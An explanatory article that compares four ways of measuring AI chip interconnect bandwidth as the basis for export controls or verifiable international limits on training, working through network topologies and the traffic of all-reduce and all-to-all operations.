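# Which bandwidth should a cap on AI chip interconnects measure?

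## What are the candidate bandwidth figures, and what would a cap on them be for?

An interconnect is the set of links and switches that AI chips use to exchange data while they train or run a model together. Its bandwidth is the amount of data it can carry per second, and a cap on it would be a legal limit on that rate. Such a cap could matter because the largest models need thousands of chips working in step, and chips that exchange data slowly are much less useful for that job, however fast each one computes. But engineers use at least four different figures for the bandwidth of a group of chips, and a cap on one can forbid a machine that a cap on another would allow.

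### Why chips have to exchange data

A single chip has too little memory to train a large model and would take too long. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, gives rough numbers for both limits. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes about 200 GB to store. Training often takes four to ten times as much memory as the model itself, because the machine must also hold gradients (the correction for each parameter), activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) and the optimizer's own records. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory. One chip would need more than three years to train even a model of 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read).

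*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares the two limits for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Memory alone requires at least 102 H100s. Finishing the training run in 60 days requires about 18,500, if the chips sustain 40% of their peak speed. Meta reported using more than 16,000. On the same assumptions, 102 chips could hold the model but would need about thirty years to train it. Because of this gap, a bandwidth cap might leave chips useful in small groups while stopping them from working in very large ones.

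The four common ways to divide work among chips send different data between them. Most of the sizes below come from Avesani and colleagues' running example, a small model of about 128 million parameters on eight chips.

In data parallelism, every chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. Before each update, the copies must combine their gradients, usually through an all-reduce, which sums data held on many chips and gives every chip the result. In the example, each chip contributes about 256 MB of gradients per update, and this amount grows with model size.

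Pipeline parallelism cuts the model into consecutive blocks of layers and puts each block on a different chip. A chip sends its activations to the next chip and gets the matching gradients back. Each boundary carries about 50 MB in each direction for every small batch of text.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer. Each chip then holds only partial results, which the chips have to combine in every layer, typically with two all-reduces on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. Each all-reduce has the same 50 MB payload of activations, but a 12-layer model performs 48 of them, for a total of about 2.4 GB per batch. The chips usually cannot do other work during these all-reduces.

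Expert parallelism applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each token goes to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, so the tokens must travel to them and back in an all-to-all, an operation in which every chip sends different data to every other chip. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, uses eight of 256 experts for each token. Xu and colleagues calculate that a chip handling 512 tokens would send 58.7 MB and receive about as much back if all the chosen experts were on other chips.

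Large runs mix these methods. Meta spread each copy of Llama 3.1 405B over 128 chips, with eight-way tensor parallelism and a sixteen-stage pipeline, and ran many copies in data parallel.

### From the chip to the cluster

Data leave a chip through its links, which are high-speed connections to other chips or to switches. A switch is a separate chip that forwards data between links. The chips joined by the fastest links available form a scale-up domain. For years, a domain had eight chips in one server. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) describes growth to 72 chips in a rack and plans for domains of 1,152. A slower scale-out network joins the domains into a cluster.

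For its eight-chip HGX B200 server, NVIDIA lists 14.4 TB/s of link bandwidth among the chips, 18 times the 0.8 TB/s it lists for networking. The exact boundary of a scale-up domain is less clear than the terms suggest. Xu and colleagues note that the terms are not yet standard. They count a group of chips as a scale-up domain if it sustains the bandwidth and short delays that its workload requires, whatever the number of chips. That definition is sensible for engineering but would be awkward in a legal text, since the same hardware could qualify for one workload and not for another.

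Bandwidth figures are often confused because they follow different conventions for units and direction. Network engineers usually count bits, while chip makers usually count bytes of eight bits, so an 800 Gb/s network port is the same as a 100 GB/s port. Links also carry traffic both ways at once. A one-way rate counts one direction, while a two-way rate adds both and is usually twice as large. A regulator who got both conventions wrong in the same direction would be off by a factor of sixteen. Devraj and colleagues list the B200 chip at 900 GB/s, which is the one-way rate, while NVIDIA lists it at 1.8 TB/s, which is the two-way rate. NVIDIA's two-way figure for the older H100 is also 900 GB/s.

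### Four figures from one server

NVIDIA's HGX H100 server is small enough to illustrate all four candidate bandwidth figures. It has eight H100s and four switch chips, and each H100 is linked to all four switches. The bandwidths in the table are two-way.

| Figure | What it measures | HGX H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-chip link bandwidth | The total rate at which one chip can exchange data with other chips over all its links | 900 GB/s |
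| Aggregate domain bandwidth | Per-chip link bandwidth summed over every chip in the scale-up domain | 7.2 TB/s |
| Bisection bandwidth | The smallest total link capacity between two equal halves of the network, over all ways of halving it | 3.6 TB/s |
| Bandwidth per unit of compute | Link bandwidth divided by computing speed | About 0.9 bytes per 1,000 operations |

The aggregate is eight times 900 GB/s. It counts every byte twice, once when it leaves a chip and once when it arrives at another. The bisection figure is the bandwidth between two halves of the server, with four chips in each. Four chips can exchange at most four times 900 GB/s with the other four, and the switches are fast enough to carry all of it, so every way of halving the server gives the 3.6 TB/s that NVIDIA publishes.

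The ratio of bandwidth to computing speed depends on which speed is used. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 0.91 bytes per thousand operations. NVIDIA's table for the server lists a speed about twice as high, because the figure is for "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its calculations. Using that speed lowers the ratio for the same chip to 0.45.

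Within this server, the choice of unit hardly matters, since anyone who knows the per-chip rate and the chip's speed can calculate the other figures. In bigger and newer machines, the figures don't all increase at the same rate. When NVIDIA introduced the H100, it compared 256 of its earlier A100 chips, in domains of eight, with 256 H100s in a single domain. A per-chip measure would have shown only a modest upgrade, because per-chip link bandwidth rose by half, from 600 to 900 GB/s, while bisection bandwidth rose elevenfold, from 6.4 to 70 TB/s.

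The ratio can mislead in a different way, because it stays the same when link bandwidth and computing speed rise together. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for its newer Rubin chip give 3.6 TB/s of link bandwidth, four times the H100's, and about four times the H100's 16-bit computing speed. Rubin's ratio is therefore 0.9 bytes per thousand operations, practically the same as the H100's. A cap on per-chip bandwidth set at the H100's level would forbid Rubin, but a cap on the ratio at the H100's level would allow it.

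### Two reasons to want a cap

One purpose of a cap is to keep capable hardware from a rival. The United States pursued this in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. According to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, the rule covered chips that had a two-way transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more and also met a test of computing speed.

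A bandwidth cap is a means of limiting a rival's ability to train models, and should be judged by whether it does so. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, BIS concluded that the slightly slower chips Nvidia went on selling to Chinese customers offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". American policy has since loosened in some respects. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) judge that the decision to sell China H200s, a stronger relative of the H100, helps Chinese firms make up for their shortage of computing power in frontier training, at least in the short term.

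The other purpose of a cap is to help verify international agreements. Parties might want to keep running models for their users while assuring one another that nobody is training a very large new one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose to do this with pods, small sets of chips with fast links inside and restricted links to the outside. This could work because running a model requires far less outside traffic than training one. A pod of 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B has to take in only the users' tokens, about 85 KB/s by their estimate. In ordinary data-parallel training, the same pod would have to exchange gradients at 131 GB/s in each direction, about 1.5 million times as much. Scher and Thiergart expect that better methods of distributed training could cut the gradient traffic ten-thousandfold. Training would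 then need only about 150 times as much traffic, which is still enough of a gap for a cap to work, but not a comfortable one.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets thresholds for training runs and counts networking equipment as AI hardware, along with the chips. One policy can also serve both purposes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that exporters could send chips with limited networking to countries that would not receive normal ones.

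The choice of unit depends on the cap's purpose, because the purpose determines what the enforcer can measure. An exporter controls an item until it is sold and often has little control afterwards. The buyer then decides how many chips to connect, and with what switches and cables, so the cluster's bisection bandwidth doesn't exist at the time of sale. An export rule therefore works best with a figure that an official can read off the product: per-chip link bandwidth, the ratio, or, if the product is a complete server or rack, the aggregate.

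Under an inspected agreement, the cluster exists and inspectors can check how its parts connect. The agreement can therefore cap bandwidth across a chosen boundary and leave the links inside it fast. This limit resembles bisection bandwidth, which also measures capacity across a cut, but the agreement fixes the cut and the two sides need not be equal. A per-chip cap fits this purpose badly because running a large model also takes fast links. Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision does not fit on eight H100s, and Meta serves it on sixteen, with tensor parallelism inside each server of eight. A per-chip cap tight enough to stop training would probably slow this permitted use as well. An exporter may not mind that, or may even want it, but it would be a serious defect for parties who signed on the understanding that they could keep running their models.

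### Three tests for a unit

Some supporters of limits on training would not base them on bandwidth. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) accept that interconnect bandwidth is crucial for large training clusters, but consider measures of it too complex and too variable to trigger a pause in AI development. They prefer to count operations and use bandwidth for secondary checks. Their objection is fair for "interconnect bandwidth" in general, but whether it holds for one exactly defined figure depends on the figure, and judging that requires a standard.

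In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute, the total number of operations in a training run, as a regulatory measure, partly because it tracks risk, is easy to measure and hard to circumvent, and outsiders can verify it without learning proprietary details. Three tests for a bandwidth unit follow fairly directly from these reasons.

The bandwidth measure should track training capability. Machines that score higher should train large models faster, so that a cap on the score limits training speed. This test also covers circumvention, because a figure that a builder can lower without losing training speed is a poor measure of training capability.

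Vendors should report the unit the same way, so that a number means the same thing on two data sheets. This can easily fail even for the simplest of the four figures. For example, 900 GB/s is the bandwidth of an H100 counted in both directions, but also that of a B200 counted in one.

Finally, an outsider should be able to measure the unit without access to the proprietary design of the chip or network. A data sheet normally states the most the links could carry. A test on a working machine measures what Xu and colleagues call effective bandwidth, the rate that remains after the network's layout, routing, protocol overhead and competing traffic have reduced it. A cap has to specify which of these it limits. Otherwise, an inspector could measure a machine well below the cap even though the data-sheet figure for its links is well above it.

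## How does a network's layout separate the figures from one another?

In NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 server, bisection bandwidth is half of aggregate bandwidth. In larger networks it is often less than half, because builders avoid installing the many switches and cables needed for full capacity between distant chips. How much less depends on the topology, or layout of the links. Sixty-four identical chips with the same link bandwidth per chip can have a bisection bandwidth of 16 TB/s in one layout and 0.5 TB/s in another.

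### Cutting a network in half

Picture the network as a graph, in which chips and switches are points and every link is a line with a capacity. Pick half of the N chips and call this set S. Some links must be cut to separate S from the other chips, and c(S) is the smallest total capacity that does it. The bisection bandwidth B is the lowest value of c(S) for any choice of S:

B = min c(S), over all sets S that contain N/2 chips

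*Bisection (Band)Width of Product Networks with Application to Data Centers* (Arjona Aroca and Fernández Anta, 2012) defines a network's "bisection width" as the smallest number of links whose removal splits the network into two halves. If all links are equally fast, the bisection bandwidth is this width times the speed of one link. The paper counts both directions of each link, so its bandwidths are twice the one-way figures used below.

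"Half" should mean half of the chips. Hoefler, Bonato and colleagues (2022) define it this way in *HammingMesh*, with an equal number of AI chips on each side and no condition on the switches. A rule that halved the "endpoints" could give a different answer, because Xu and colleagues use that word for anything that sends or receives data, including separate memory units but not switches.

Finding the worst cut is NP-hard (Abdu Jyothi, Singla and colleagues, *Measuring and Understanding Throughput of Network Topologies*, 2014), which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large network. Regular layouts are easier because they are symmetrical, but the general formula for the torus, a grid whose rows close into rings, was still an open problem for almost 20 years until Arjona Aroca and Fernández Anta proved it.

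### Sixty-four chips in several layouts

Suppose each of 64 chips can send 500 GB/s and receive 500 GB/s at the same time. Per-chip link bandwidth, b, is then 500 GB/s, and aggregate bandwidth, N × b, is 32 TB/s. Neither figure depends on where the links go.

In a ring, each chip divides its bandwidth b of 500 GB/s between links to its two neighbours, so each link carries 250 GB/s. Splitting the ring into equal halves requires cutting at least two links, and two on opposite sides are enough. The bisection bandwidth is therefore 2 × b/2 = b, or 0.5 TB/s. This doesn't depend on the number of chips, so a ring of 4,096 would have the same bisection bandwidth as a ring of 64, and all traffic from one half to the other would have to pass through the equivalent of one chip's links.

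In a **3D torus**, the chips form a k × k × k grid. Each chip links to six neighbours, with the last chip in every row linked back to the first. Each link gets a sixth of the chip's bandwidth b, or 83.3 GB/s. A flat cut through the middle crosses k² rows twice each, because the rows are rings. That makes 2k² links and a bisection bandwidth of 2k² × b/6 = k²b/3. For the 4 × 4 × 4 torus, this is 32 links and about 2.7 TB/s. If k is even, no other way of halving the chips cuts fewer links. If k is odd, a flat cut cannot divide the chips equally and the smallest cut has steps in it, so a 5 × 5 × 5 torus has a bisection width of 62 links rather than the 50 given by 2k².

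With a **non-blocking switch**, every chip can send its full 500 GB/s into a switch that carries any pattern of traffic at full speed. Separating the 64 chips into two halves means cutting 32 links, so the bisection bandwidth is Nb/2, or 16 TB/s. No layout can exceed this, because half of the chips cannot send more than their links carry.

The switch thus has six times the bisection bandwidth of the torus. For a k × k × k torus in general, the ratio is k³b/2 divided by k²b/3, or 1.5k, so it grows with the size of the machine. For 4,096 chips, which form a 16 × 16 × 16 torus, the ratio is 24. It grows because the switch's bisection bandwidth is proportional to the number of chips, k³, while that of the torus is proportional to the area of the cut, k².

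No single switch has enough ports for thousands of chips, so builders combine many small switches in layers, often as a tree. Solomonik (2016) explains in *Network interconnect topologies* that if every link in a binary tree has the same speed, the bisection bandwidth is that of one link at the top. For the 64 chips, that would be 0.5 TB/s, as low as the ring's. A fat tree avoids this by adding capacity towards the top.

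Twelve 16-port switches are enough to connect the example's 64 chips. Eight of them form the lower layer, each with eight chips below it and eight links going up, and the other four join these uplinks. Half of the chips sit under four lower switches, which together have 32 uplinks of 500 GB/s each, so the bisection bandwidth is 16 TB/s, the same as with one big switch. *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture* (Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat, 2008) describes a three-layer version that gives 27,648 computers full bandwidth using only 48-port switches. According to the paper, some set of paths uses all the bandwidth for any traffic pattern, but the routing software still has to find it, and ordinary routing can send too much traffic down the same path.

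**A fat tree with oversubscription.** If every lower switch loses four of its eight uplinks, chips under the same switch can still exchange data at 500 GB/s, but all eight share 2 TB/s to the rest of the network. Engineers call this 2:1 oversubscription because the capacity below the switch is twice the capacity above it. At a ratio of r:1, the bisection bandwidth is Nb/(2r), which is 8 TB/s at 2:1 and 4 TB/s at 4:1. At 6:1, the fat tree has the same bisection bandwidth as the torus.

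| Layout | Bisection bandwidth | 64 chips | 4,096 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | b | 0.5 TB/s | 0.5 TB/s |
| 2D torus, k × k | kb/2 | 2 TB/s | 16 TB/s |
| 3D torus, k × k × k | k²b/3 | 2.7 TB/s | 42.7 TB/s |
| Fat tree, 4:1 oversubscription | Nb/8 | 4 TB/s | 256 TB/s |
| Non-blocking switch or fat tree | Nb/2 | 16 TB/s | 1,024 TB/s |
| *Aggregate, in every layout* | *Nb (not a bisection)* | *32 TB/s* | *2,048 TB/s* |

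Oversubscription is common. Al-Fares and colleagues gave 2.5:1 to 8:1 as the typical range for data centres in 2008. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a training network at Meta for more than 100,000 chips, with a ratio of 2.8:1 between its large zones. The network for Llama 3 had a ratio of 7:1. With the same number of chips and the same ports, going from 7:1 to 2.8:1 would multiply the capacity between zones by 2.5 without changing the per-chip figure.

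Cost is the main reason to accept a lower bisection bandwidth. Hoefler and colleagues priced the switches and cables for clusters of about 16,000 chips at 2022 prices and simulated an all-to-all on each. The non-blocking fat tree cost $680 million and let the chips use 99% of their link bandwidth. A fat tree with about 4:1 oversubscription cost $271 million and reached 24%. A 2D torus cost $39.5 million and reached 1.1%, but it achieved 91% of the theoretical best in an all-reduce. So a low bisection bandwidth doesn't necessarily mean that the design is bad or that someone is trying to get under a limit.

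### What a cap on each figure would allow

A cap of 50 TB/s on aggregate bandwidth would allow at most 100 of these chips. That limit is the same whether the chips are connected in a ring or through a non-blocking switch, although with 100 chips the switched network has 50 times as much bandwidth between its halves (the bisection bandwidth).

The bisection cap allows 200 chips on a non-blocking switch, the full 4,096 in a 3D torus, and a ring of any length. A cap on per-chip bandwidth that allows the chip doesn't limit how many a builder can connect, because each chip has 500 GB/s whether the network contains two chips or 4,096.

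Bisection bandwidth depends on both size and layout, so very different machines can have the same value. In the table, 64 chips on a switch and 4,096 chips in a 2D torus both have a bisection bandwidth of 16 TB/s. An official who knew only that figure could not tell the two machines apart. An official who also knew the number of chips and the per-chip rate could calculate how far the network falls short of Nb/2, which would give some idea of its layout.

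Published comparisons of layouts need care for the same reason. The factor of 1.5k assumes that a chip has the same total bandwidth in both layouts. McClure, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance*, instead give every link the same speed, although a chip has six links in their 3D torus and one in their fat tree. If each link in the 64-chip torus ran at 500 GB/s, its bisection bandwidth would be 16 TB/s, the same as the switch's, but only because each chip in the torus would have 3,000 GB/s in total. McClure and colleagues acknowledge this extra bandwidth and also calculate the link speeds each layout would need for equal performance.

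*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) compares 8,000 racks on the ground, joined by a layered switch network, with 8,000 satellites in a 20 × 20 × 20 torus. The ground network has a bisection bandwidth of 28,800 TB/s and the torus has 10 TB/s, a factor of 2,880. Van Berkel presents this as a difference between topologies, but most of it comes from the links. Each rack has 7,200 GB/s and each satellite has 75 GB/s, a factor of 96. The layout accounts for the remaining factor of 30, which is 1.5 times the torus's side length of 20.

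Two torus networks with the same number of chips and the same per-chip rate can still differ in bisection bandwidth, because a torus need not be a cube. *Network Partitioning and Avoidable Contention* (2020) proves that, of two equal-sized blocks in a torus, the one whose longest side is shorter has more internal bisection bandwidth. For 512 chips, an 8 × 8 × 8 cube has 128 links across the middle, while a 4 × 4 × 32 block has 32. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that both shapes are in use on Google's TPU v4. The machine's optical switches can also rearrange some of the links between blocks without recabling, and on 128 chips one such "twisted" arrangement raised all-to-all throughput by 63%.

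Bisection bandwidth only considers cuts into equal halves, so it can miss a tighter bottleneck around a smaller part of the network, as Abdu Jyothi and colleagues note. Suppose that 48 of the 64 chips are on a non-blocking switch, and the other 16 are on a second switch with a single 500 GB/s link to the first. The halving that cuts the least bandwidth groups those 16 with 16 of the well-connected chips. It cuts the 500 GB/s link and another 8 TB/s between the well-connected chips, so the bisection bandwidth is 8.5 TB/s. That is slightly more than for the fat tree with 2:1 oversubscription, even though a quarter of the chips are nearly isolated from the rest.

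Bisection bandwidth is also only an upper limit on what the network can deliver. Data that travel over five links take up capacity on all five, so a network with long paths can run out of total capacity before any one cut is full. Abdu Jyothi and colleagues prove that, of two networks, the one with more capacity across its worst cut can have the lower throughput. Their proof uses the sparsest cut, a related measure that doesn't require equal halves, so dropping that requirement would not fix the problem.

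Two clusters with the same oversubscription ratio can also perform differently. *MonkeyTree* (2026) compares ways of managing traffic when many training jobs share 2,048 chips. Under one method, at 4:1 oversubscription, the 99th-percentile slowdown was 10% with 256 chips per rack and 27% with 128, although both clusters have the same bisection bandwidth by the formula above. Smaller racks forced more jobs to spread over several racks and compete for the uplinks. This matters less for a single training run that fills the whole cluster, which is the case a cap mainly addresses.

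### Where the boundary goes

So far, the 64 chips have been the whole machine. If they are one rack among many, whoever writes the cap has to decide whether it applies inside the rack, at its edge or to the whole cluster.

Two example clusters each have 64 racks of 64 chips. In the first, a non-blocking switch connects the chips in each rack at 500 GB/s per chip, and every chip has a separate 50 GB/s port to a non-blocking scale-out network. This tenfold ratio is realistic, since Devraj and colleagues describe the links inside a scale-up domain as about ten times as fast as the network between domains. The second cluster is a single 16 × 16 × 16 torus, with a 4 × 4 × 4 block in each rack. Google built TPU v4 in this shape, with 96 optical links leaving each rack, but the speeds here are those of the running example, not Google's.

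| Boundary | Switched racks | One large torus |
|---|---|---|
| Between the halves of one rack, over links inside it | 16 TB/s | 1.3 TB/s |
| Between one rack and everything outside it | 3.2 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Between the halves of the whole cluster | 102.4 TB/s | 42.7 TB/s |

The order of the two designs changes twice between the single rack and the whole cluster. Inside a rack, the switched design has twelve times the bandwidth of the torus. The torus figure is half the 2.7 TB/s of the stand-alone machine because the block's wraparound links now run to other racks. At the edge of the rack, the torus has 2.5 times the bandwidth of the switched design, since all six faces of the block have links to its neighbours. Across the whole cluster, the switched design again has more bandwidth.

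A cap of 5 TB/s on the bandwidth leaving a rack would therefore allow the switched cluster and forbid the torus, while a cap of 50 TB/s on the bisection of the whole cluster would allow the torus and forbid the switched cluster. Neither result is much evidence of which machine trains models faster. If an agreement didn't specify the boundary, each side would have a reason to choose the one that suited its own hardware.

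The whole-cluster figure is also easy to misread because it can rise while bandwidth per chip falls. Moving the boundary from one switched rack to all 64 raises total bisection bandwidth from 16 to 102.4 TB/s, but only because there are 64 times as many chips. Bisection bandwidth per chip falls from 250 GB/s to 25 GB/s.

Aggregate domain bandwidth also depends on where the boundary is drawn, which depends mainly on how a scale-up domain is defined. In the switched cluster, each rack is a domain with an aggregate of 32 TB/s, and adding racks doesn't change that figure. The torus has the same fast links throughout, so all 4,096 chips arguably form one domain, with an aggregate of 2,048 TB/s. Xu and colleagues define a domain as a bounded set of endpoints that can reach one another under a common system of addressing, routing and management. Under that definition, the boundary depends partly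 on configuration, so an operator might be able to divide one domain into several on paper without moving any cables.

Large clusters have more boundaries than these. Meta's network has racks, zones of many racks, buildings, and groups of buildings. Si and colleagues report the same 2.8:1 ratio between buildings as between zones, so a bandwidth figure would hardly distinguish the two. Delay would distinguish them. Compared with two chips in the same rack, delay is 7 times as long between racks in a zone, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings. None of the four candidate units includes delay.

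Measured bandwidth also depends on what counts as a single chip. Van Berkel considers packing the computing power of eight satellites into one, which would turn the 20 × 20 × 20 torus into a 10 × 10 × 10 torus. The total computing power would stay the same, but if each link kept its speed, the bisection bandwidth would fall to a quarter, because a cut through the middle would cross a quarter as many links. Traffic among the eight former neighbours would run inside one satellite, so a measure of the links between satellites would not count it.

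## Which bandwidth does each part of training use?

The same 64 chips can have 32 times as much bisection bandwidth in one layout as in another, but this affects training only if a lot of traffic has to cross between the two halves of the network. In an all-reduce, chips add data together along the way, so little has to cross and the speed depends mainly on each chip's own links. Bisection bandwidth often limits an all-to-all, because the data can't be added together and half of it has to cross.

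### The all-reduce limit

Suppose n chips each hold M bytes of gradients and all of them need the sum. In the simplest case, each chip holds a single number. Patarasuk and Yuan, in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, proved that summing these numbers and giving every chip the result takes at least 2(n − 1) messages. The proof starts with two chips, which need two messages, and shows that each additional chip adds at least two more. This minimum is achievable because n − 1 chips can send their numbers to the last one, which adds them to its own and sends the total back to each.

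For M bytes, the total traffic is therefore at least 2(n − 1)M. If the chips share this equally, each sends 2(n − 1)M/n, and if they don't, some chip sends more. With a one-way bandwidth of b per chip, this gives

all-reduce time ≥ 2(n − 1)/n × M/b

For 64 chips with 1 GB each and 500 GB/s, the limit is 3.9 ms. With 4,096 chips it rises only to 4.0 ms, because the first factor is already close to 2 at 64 chips. The bandwidth in the formula must be the one-way rate.

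A ring reaches this limit in two phases. Each chip divides its data into n pieces. In the first phase, each chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that piece and passes on the sum. After n − 1 steps, every chip holds the total for one piece. In the second phase, these totals travel round the ring for another n − 1 steps, until every chip has all of them. Each chip has then sent 2(n − 1) pieces of M/n bytes, which is the minimum. In the example's ring, each chip has two links of 250 GB/s, so the machine sends half of the data in each direction to keep both links busy.

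The ring's tiny bisection is enough because mostly sums cross it, and the sum of 32 chips' gradients takes up no more space than one chip's gradients. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) proves that each piece of data must cross any cut at least once in each direction, so the minimum is M each way, however many chips there are. In the example, 1 GB takes 2 ms to cross the ring's bisection of 0.5 TB/s, less than the 4 ms the chips need for sending. The ring method, however, sends nearly 2 GB each way, which just fills the bisection for those 4 ms. Bisection bandwidth becomes the tighter limit only if it falls below about b/2, or 0.25 TB/s here.

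The other layouts take 4 ms too. Patarasuk and Yuan show that on any tree of switches, the chips can form a ring in which no two transfers compete for a link. On the fat tree with 4:1 oversubscription, the ring can pass through all eight chips under one switch before it moves to the next. Only one chip under each switch then sends traffic out of it, using 500 GB/s of the available 1 TB/s.

The 3D torus needs a different method because, according to *Swing* (2024), a paper on faster all-reduces for tori, there is no known way to run a separate ring through each port in more than two dimensions. The chips can instead divide the data into three parts and sum each part along one dimension at a time, starting each part in a different dimension so that all six links stay busy. The formula for tori in *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, an online textbook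 on training with Google's TPU chips, also gives 4 ms. In the chapter's test of the second phase alone, TPU v5e chips reached about 95% of the links' stated speed.

### The all-to-all limit

In an all-to-all, each chip divides its M bytes into n different shares, keeps one and sends one to every other chip. Each of the n/2 chips on one side of the bisection has a share of M/n bytes for each of the n/2 chips on the other. Multiplying these gives nM/4 bytes in each direction. If the bisection bandwidth is B, then

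all-to-all time ≥ nM/(4B)

A chip must also send (n − 1)M/n bytes through its own links, which takes at least (n − 1)/n × M/b. The longer of this time and the bisection time sets the limit. *Efficient all-to-all Collective Communication Schedules for Direct-connect Topologies* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) expresses the bisection limit as a maximum rate of 4B/n² between any pair of chips.

With 1 GB on each of the 64 chips, each half of the chips must send 16 GB to the other half. This takes 32 ms on the ring and 6 ms on the torus. It would take 1 ms on the non-blocking switch, but each chip needs 2 ms to send its data, so the all-to-all takes 2 ms. The table's transfer times exclude the start-up delay of each message.

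| Layout | All-reduce, 64 or 4,096 chips | All-to-all, 64 chips | All-to-all, 4,096 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 4 ms | 32 ms | 2,048 ms |
| 3D torus | 4 ms | 6 ms | 24 ms |
| Non-blocking switch or fat tree | 4 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms |

How To Scale Your Model says that an all-to-all on a ring takes a quarter as long as the second phase of an all-reduce. This seems to contradict the table because the textbook fixes the total data across all chips, so each chip starts the all-to-all with only 1/n of it, while in the table each chip starts with 1 GB in both operations.

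Bisection bandwidth can also rank two layouts wrongly for an all-to-all. The fat tree with 4:1 oversubscription has a bisection bandwidth of 4 TB/s, compared with the torus's 2.7 TB/s, and the formula gives a time of 4 ms for the fat tree. But the eight chips under each switch have to send 7 GB to the other 56 chips over uplinks that together carry 1 TB/s. This takes 7 ms, slightly longer than on the torus.

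Basu and colleagues tested their schedules on 27 servers in a 3 × 3 × 3 torus at the Texas Advanced Computing Center and came near the theoretical maximum, with up to 1.6 times the throughput of an earlier scheduling program. Traffic in a torus passes through intermediate machines, and the maximum depends on how they forward it, which none of the four units includes. On this torus, the limit was about 9 GB/s per server if the network cards forwarded the traffic themselves, and 6 GB/s if it had to go through the servers.

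According to the two formulas, a cap on bisection bandwidth would slow all-to-alls among the 64 chips if it were below nb/4, or 8 TB/s, but would slow all-reduces only if it were below about 0.25 TB/s. A cap between those values would therefore slow all-to-alls without affecting all-reduces. For 4,096 chips, that range widens to about 0.25 to 512 TB/s.

### From kinds of parallelism to units

| Kind of parallelism | Operation | How often | What limits its speed |
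|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | All-reduce of activations | Four times per layer | Per-chip link bandwidth inside the scale-up domain |
| Pipeline | Transfer to a neighbouring chip | Once each way per batch, at each boundary | Bandwidth between those two chips |
| Data | All-reduce of gradients | Once per update | Usually per-chip bandwidth on the scale-out network |
| Expert | All-to-all of tokens | Four times per expert layer | Bisection bandwidth among the chips that share the experts, or their per-chip bandwidth if the network is non-blocking |

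These kinds of parallelism need very different rates. The rough estimates here use the calculation times that Avesani and colleagues assume for their small example model. With tensor parallelism over eight chips, each chip sends about 88 MB per all-reduce and does four all-reduces for every 9 ms of calculation, an average of 39 GB/s. A pipeline stage with two layers sends about 0.8 GB/s if the pipeline stays full. With data parallelism, a chip sends 448 MB after about 1.4 seconds of calculation, an average of 0.3 GB/s. Larger models have different values, but the order explains why tensor parallelism usually stays inside a server or rack while the other two run between servers or racks.

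According to *networking for LLM training*, a set of technical notes, 99% of the pairs of chips in a large network never communicate during a run that combines data, pipeline and tensor parallelism. At least 75% of the traffic comes from tensor parallelism, which involves fewer than 0.04% of the pairs. The notes conclude that such runs don't need a non-blocking fat tree.

Those figures are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models add four all-to-alls per expert layer, according to *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024). One sends the tokens out, another brings the results back, and the backward pass repeats both. The survey adds that this traffic can become the main limit on efficiency. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which covers a widely used training library,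 sending out 200 MB at 50 GB/s takes several milliseconds, and such transfers add up to hundreds or thousands of milliseconds over a whole update.

Mixture-of-experts models therefore respond to bisection bandwidth much more than dense ones do. The relevant bisection is that of the group of chips the experts are divided among. If all the experts fit in one rack, their all-to-alls never leave it, and a cap on the bisection of the whole cluster would not slow them. Builders have good reason to keep the group small. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) compares an all-to-all inside one eight-chip H100 server with one across two servers. The chips can send 8 × 450 GB/s in total inside the server, but the two servers can send only 2 × 400 GB/s to each other, so the same total amount of data takes 4.5 times as long.

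Software can also reduce the traffic by putting experts on the same chip if they often process the same tokens. *Mozart* (2026), a hardware and software design for training these models, shows that the volume is proportional to the number of copies of each token that the chips send. A token that goes to eight experts normally needs eight copies, but two experts on the same chip can share one.

Aggregate domain bandwidth isn't in the table because it seldom sets a limit by itself. Doubling the number of chips in an all-reduce doubles the aggregate but also roughly doubles the total traffic, so the time stays about the same. The aggregate is more informative for an all-to-all of a fixed number of tokens in a non-blocking domain, because each added chip takes over part of the sending. The 8 × 450 GB/s above is a one-way aggregate of this kind.

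### Delay, and switches that do the adding

The formulas so far ignore the delay before each message arrives. How To Scale Your Model puts it at about a microsecond per hop between TPUs. On a TPU v5e link, the delay is therefore longer than the transfer for any message smaller than about 45 kB.

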